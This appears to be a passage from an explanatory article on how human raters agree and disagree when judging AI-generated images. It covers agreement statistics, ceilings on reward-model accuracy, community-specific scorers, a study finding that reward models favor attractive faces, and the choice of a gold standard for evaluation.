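If the two raters agree on 85 of 100 pictures and chance agreement is 0.82, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For a forced choice between two pictures in random order, chance agreement is 0.5, so the 65.3 percent agreement for ImageReward gives a kappa of 0.31 and the 78.1 percent for HPDv2 gives 0.56. Weighted kappa penalizes a three-point gap on a rating scale more than a one-point gap, and Fleiss' kappa is used for three or more raters.

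Measured agreement between raters can depend considerably on how ties are handled. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs. When two annotators both chose a picture, they agreed 83.8 percent of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.68. With ties included as a third answer, Fleiss' kappa was 0.49, so much of the disagreement was about whether the pictures differed enough to choose one. Each annotator still favored the newly trained generator on every set of prompts, which shows that raters can disagree about many individual pairs and agree about which generator is better.

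Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with several kinds of scale:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the average squared difference between two scores. Alpha is one minus the disagreement between scores for the same picture divided by the disagreement between scores drawn from all the pictures. Suppose two raters' scores for the same picture differ by 0.5 on this measure. If the pictures range from awful to excellent, scores drawn at random might differ by 2.5, and alpha is 0.8. If the pictures come from two similar checkpoints, random scores might differ by only 0.8, and alpha falls to about 0.38, though the raters are as consistent as before.

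The same caution applies to the table's rates of agreement within one point. If 40 percent of scores are 3, 25 percent each are 2 and 4, and 5 percent each are 1 and 5, three scores drawn at random fall within one point of each other about half the time. With that distribution, agreement of 75 or 85 percent is only about 25 or 35 points above chance.

### How accurate can a reward model be?

Disagreement puts a ceiling on measured accuracy. Suppose most people would prefer one picture in each pair, and each rater picks that picture with probability q. Two raters agree if both pick it or both pick the other one:

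a = q² + (1 − q)²

Here a is the rate at which two raters agree. Solving for q gives:

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree 65 percent of the time, a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater at most about 77 percent of the time. For HPDv2, where raters agree 78.1 percent of the time, the ceiling is 87.5 percent.

A reward model can predict a person's choices more accurately than other people can. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it predicted users' choices 70.5 percent of the time, against 68.0 percent for other people guessing those choices. But a model that has learned the average taste doesn't have each guesser's quirks, so it can score higher without detecting anything in the images that people miss.

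The formula assumes that raters decide independently, that they can't declare ties, and that q is the same for every rater and every pair. The last assumption is clearly wrong, since some pairs are much easier than others. If all raters agreed on 30.6 percent of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, two raters would agree 65.3 percent of the time, as ImageReward's annotators did, but the ceiling would also be 65.3 percent. When q varies between pairs, the ceiling can be anywhere from a to the value given by the formula.

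For ImageReward's annotators, that range is 65.3 to 77.7 percent. ImageReward reached 65.1 percent on its test set, so it could be close to the ceiling or well short of it. The comparison is also a little uneven, because Xu, Liu and colleagues took the test labels from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than usual. For HPDv2, the range is 78.1 to 87.5 percent. Wu and colleagues found that one annotator matched the average ranking 85.0 percent of the time, which is within that range.

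Xu, Liu and colleagues report that an annotator matched the annotators' majority only 53.9 percent of the time, less often than one annotator matched another. That can't happen if both figures use the same votes and count them in the same way, so the difference may come from how the researchers handled tied votes. Using 53.9 percent as a human baseline would be unwise.

### Why do raters disagree?

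An agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagree. Suppose 70 percent of votes favor picture A. Every rater might be unsure and pick A 70 percent of the time, or 70 percent of raters might always pick A while the rest always pick B. In both cases, two random raters agree 58 percent of the time. Researchers can tell the cases apart by asking the same raters again. Unsure raters would match their own earlier answers 58 percent of the time, while raters with firm tastes would match them every time.

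Carelessness also makes people contradict themselves, and screening can reduce it, but even careful raters aren't fully consistent. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a rater who had spent months on the subject rescored some of the same pictures six months later, and the weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. The researchers attributed the changes to shifts in how strongly the rater reacted to errors. If one person's standard changes this much, some disagreement between people is unavoidable.

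Raters can also agree on each picture's qualities but weigh them differently. Suppose picture A scores 2 points higher than picture B on looks, and B scores 1.5 points higher on matching the prompt. A rater who weighs both equally picks A, and one who gives the prompt match double weight picks B. HPDv2's guidelines asked annotators to balance the two and also encouraged personal preference, so some of the disagreement in that dataset came from the instructions.

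Asking raters a narrower question only partly reduces disagreement. Roy and colleagues asked annotators to judge only how well images matched their prompts. The average weighted kappa was 0.68, but it ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 across pairs of annotators. For whole sets of images, Arabzadeh and colleagues found lower agreement on users' own prompts than on captions, perhaps because captions leave less room for personal taste.

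### Better questions about flaws, text and style

Eldesokey and colleagues tested how much disagreement comes from the form of the question. Their six annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, and the same six used every method. Carelessness and differences between groups of raters are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

Annotators agreed more about visible flaws when they marked areas (alpha 0.82, 95 percent interval 0.56 to 0.89) than when they gave grades (alpha 0.39, interval 0.27 to 0.50). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The marks also gave stable results with four annotators, while the grades were still unstable with six.

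Eldesokey and colleagues compared three questions about text in images. They called a disagreement extreme if the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 40 percent of the scale.

| Question | Alpha | Pictures with extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text correct, yes or no? | 0.63 | 28.75% |
| How accurate is it, from 1 to 5? | 0.81 | 18.75% |
| Is each word correct, and is there any extra text? | 0.89 | 3.9% |

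The yes-or-no question did worst, probably because annotators had to decide for themselves whether one wrong letter was enough to fail a sign. They don't have to make that decision when they judge word by word.

Some disagreement came from missing knowledge. When asked about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, annotators answered "unsure" 63 percent of the time. Showing them three reference pictures reduced this to 2.5 percent. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.47 to 0.57, and to 0.64 when annotators rated similarity instead of answering yes or no. The intervals for these three values overlap, so the drop in unsure answers is better established than the rise in agreement.

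More agreement among annotators doesn't always make a measurement more useful. Annotators may agree well about how much of a picture is flawed, but the flawed area barely separated four generators in a later test. Their scores based on marked flaws ranged only from 0.995 to 0.998, where 1 means no flaws.

### Do people need separate standards?

If a minority has a stable taste of its own, clearer questions won't remove the disagreement. One way to look for such tastes is to fit a reward model to each person and test it on choices it hasn't seen. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) sets up this test for the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices, holding out 50 pairs for each. A personal model that beats a shared one on those pairs would be evidence of stable differences between users. Users write their own prompts, though, so the advantage could partly reflect the subjects they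 like.

*Measuring Preferred Representation* fits reward models to groups instead. The researchers worked with organizations for people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. Each organization collected 400 photographs that showed how its members wanted to appear. The researchers generated pictures from the descriptions, and one designated person per community rated them from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned a small VLM on each community's ratings to produce a "community scorer".

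They tested the scorers on pictures from 40 new prompts per community. The table gives Kendall's tau, the share of picture pairs that the score and the rater rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite order. LLaVAScore uses a vision-language model to rate how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Score | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
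| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

HPSv2 predicts these ratings poorly. For the Kenyan organization for people of short stature, its ranking is almost unrelated to the rater's. A researcher who used HPSv2 as the held-out reward model could miss a serious loss of quality for this group, or report one that the group wouldn't recognize.

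The evidence for the community scorers is weaker. They had the highest correlation in all three communities, but their advantage over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They did beat the same VLM without fine-tuning, which passed 95 to 100 percent of the badly rated pictures when used as a filter. The community scorers passed 20 to 50 percent of those and 69 to 90 percent of the well-rated ones.

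The study also can't show how much members of one community disagree, because each community deliberately had only one rater. The rater for the Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments ran a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 over three months, so that the ratings would reflect agreed priorities. This made the rater a better representative, but the ratings don't record the disagreements settled along the way.

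### Can raters agree and still be wrong?

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) studied a preference for attractive faces that many raters share. Its 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. They believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference", and all of them then rated how attractive each face was.

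The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, so poor image generation couldn't explain the ranking. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both for aesthetics (p = 0.0006) and for fidelity (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger for aesthetics (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

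To see whether reward models had learned the same preference, the researchers used an image editor to change 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs of faces. They then correlated the strength of each edit with each model's score. MPS is another reward model, fine-tuned from CLIP.

| Model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Place among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
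| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.31 at most | Below 5th |
| CLIP | 0.27 at most | Below 5th |

Mannering and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from preference training, since CLIP doesn't show the same pattern. That is plausible for the four models at the top. It is less clear for ImageReward, because its correlation is no higher than the aesthetic predictor's could be and disappeared when the researchers gave it a detailed caption for each picture.

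The editor may also have changed other features along with attractiveness, so the researchers scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, which was trained on both high-quality photographs and generated pictures. Its scores correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 on each of two collections. This supports the finding, although the link is much weaker than in the edited pictures.

Optimization made the bias much more visible. The researchers ran 20 steps of ReNO on PixArt-α with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and HPSv2.1 as the reward. A separate network's estimate of attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The reward increased as the image moved away from the prompt. PickScore would be a doubtful check here because it has nearly the same bias. In a related test with three prompts, the faces also tended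 to become younger, and 61 changed from male to female while 3 changed the other way. Like the demographic audit of reward models, this shows that a rising score can hide a change in the demographics of the people shown.

### What could this do to a leaderboard?

Mannering and colleagues also used their participants' rankings to simulate an arena. When they paired the more attractive generated faces with the less attractive real ones, the generated faces finished 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to a win rate of about 67 percent. When they paired the more attractive real faces with the less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only 12 points, or about 52 percent.

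The gap in attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first case and only 10 in the second, so the second result isn't just the reverse of the first. The researchers assume that the real photographs are better pictures, so they interpret the first result as attractiveness overriding fidelity. But when participants in the second case ranked by fidelity, they put the generated faces very slightly ahead, even though those faces were less attractive. The generated faces may have looked as well made as the photographs.

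This is a vulnerability rather than a measured error in any real leaderboard. Arena's visitors also ask for landscapes, logos and many other things, so a bias about faces would affect the overall score less. The bias could matter more when a developer trains a generator on arena votes and then tests it in the same arena, since prettier faces could raise both the training reward and the score from human voters.

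### Why agreement can make the problem harder to see

Adding raters reduces random error in the majority vote but doesn't remove a bias the raters share. Suppose every rater picks the more attractive face 80 percent of the time, regardless of the picture's fidelity. Two raters then agree 68 percent of the time, which is more often than ImageReward's annotators did. The majority of nine raters picks the more attractive face 98 percent of the time, but if attractiveness is unrelated to fidelity, it picks the higher-fidelity picture only half the time.

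High agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee a less biased reward model. HPDv2's annotators agreed with one another more than ImageReward's did, yet HPSv2.1 has the strongest attractiveness bias in the table and ImageReward has the weakest of the five preference models. The two datasets contain different pictures, so this doesn't show that agreement causes bias. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's instructions helped limit its bias, since they emphasized prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, and annotators rated each picture before ranking it.

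Participants who took longer to vote tended to show less bias, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Slower voting might reduce bias, but there is stronger evidence that wording matters.

Whether it is a mistake to pick the more attractive face depends on the question. It is a correct answer when raters are asked which portrait they prefer, but probably an error when they are asked which picture has higher fidelity. If the prompt asks for an unattractive face, an attractive one is wrong no matter how many people like it.

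### What should count as the gold standard?

Suppose a developer asks people to compare an early checkpoint with a late one, and 55 percent of the votes favor the late one. Two-thirds of the voters belong to a group in which 70 percent prefer the late checkpoint, and the other third belong to a group in which 25 percent do. The share of pictures with a serious defect has also risen from 4 to 9 percent.

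| Gold standard | Verdict on the late checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Better |
| Distribution of preferences | Slightly better, 55 to 45 |
| Separate standards | Better for one group, worse for the other |
| Checkable defects | Worse |

The best argument for a majority vote is that it reduces individual noise. If each rater independently picks the better picture 75 percent of the time, the majority of nine gets it right 95 percent of the time. A developer who can release only one generator also needs a single answer. But the majority label is the same whether 51 or 95 percent of raters agree. It also discards minority preferences and keeps any bias that most raters share. Keeping only clear cases makes this worse. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 mainly on pairs with very high agreement (the paper gives the threshold as 90 percent in one place and 95 in another), so the model learned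 little about pairs on which people are divided.

**Distribution of preferences.** This standard records the share of people who choose each picture in a pair. If 60 percent choose A, a good reward model should predict 0.6, and a prediction of 0.95 counts as an error even though A won. This suits the search for a turning point, because a drop in win rate from 60 to 52 percent is a warning that a majority vote would miss. The main objection is cost, since each pair needs many votes. With ten votes on a pair and a true share of 60 percent, the standard error is about 15 points. Pooling many prompts gives a precise win rate for a checkpoint, but not the distribution for each pair. The distribution also counts careless votes as real preferences, and it changes when the mix of raters changes.

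HPSv3 doesn't meet this standard, because its training label is still one winner per pair. It predicts a mean and a spread for each picture's score, but the spread describes uncertainty about the score, not how many people would choose the other picture.

**Separate standards.** A separate standard for each group reveals that the late checkpoint in the example is much worse for a third of the voters, which the average hides. It also gives communities a say in how images depict them. But someone has to decide which groups count and who represents each one. Small groups supply few ratings, so their standards are noisy, as the modest correlations for the community scorers suggest. When groups disagree, a developer would still have to choose between them.

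Almost all raters agree on checkable defects, such as a misspelled word or a sixth finger that the prompt didn't ask for. When annotators judged text word by word, agreement (alpha) on the individual words and gaps was 0.96. An attractive face shouldn't change whether a rater marks such a defect, and a rise in the defect rate is direct evidence of damage. But a plain, dull picture can have no defects, so a generator could meet a defect-based standard while becoming less useful.

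People may also care about other things more than defects. The rater for the Kenyan organization for people with vision impairments would score a picture highly if it showed a blind student using a braille device properly in an inclusive classroom, even if the device was imperfect. Counting defects would rank that picture below a flawless one that left the student out. More serious defects at a later checkpoint are therefore good evidence that training has damaged something, but even without them, people still need to judge whether the checkpoint's pictures are any better.
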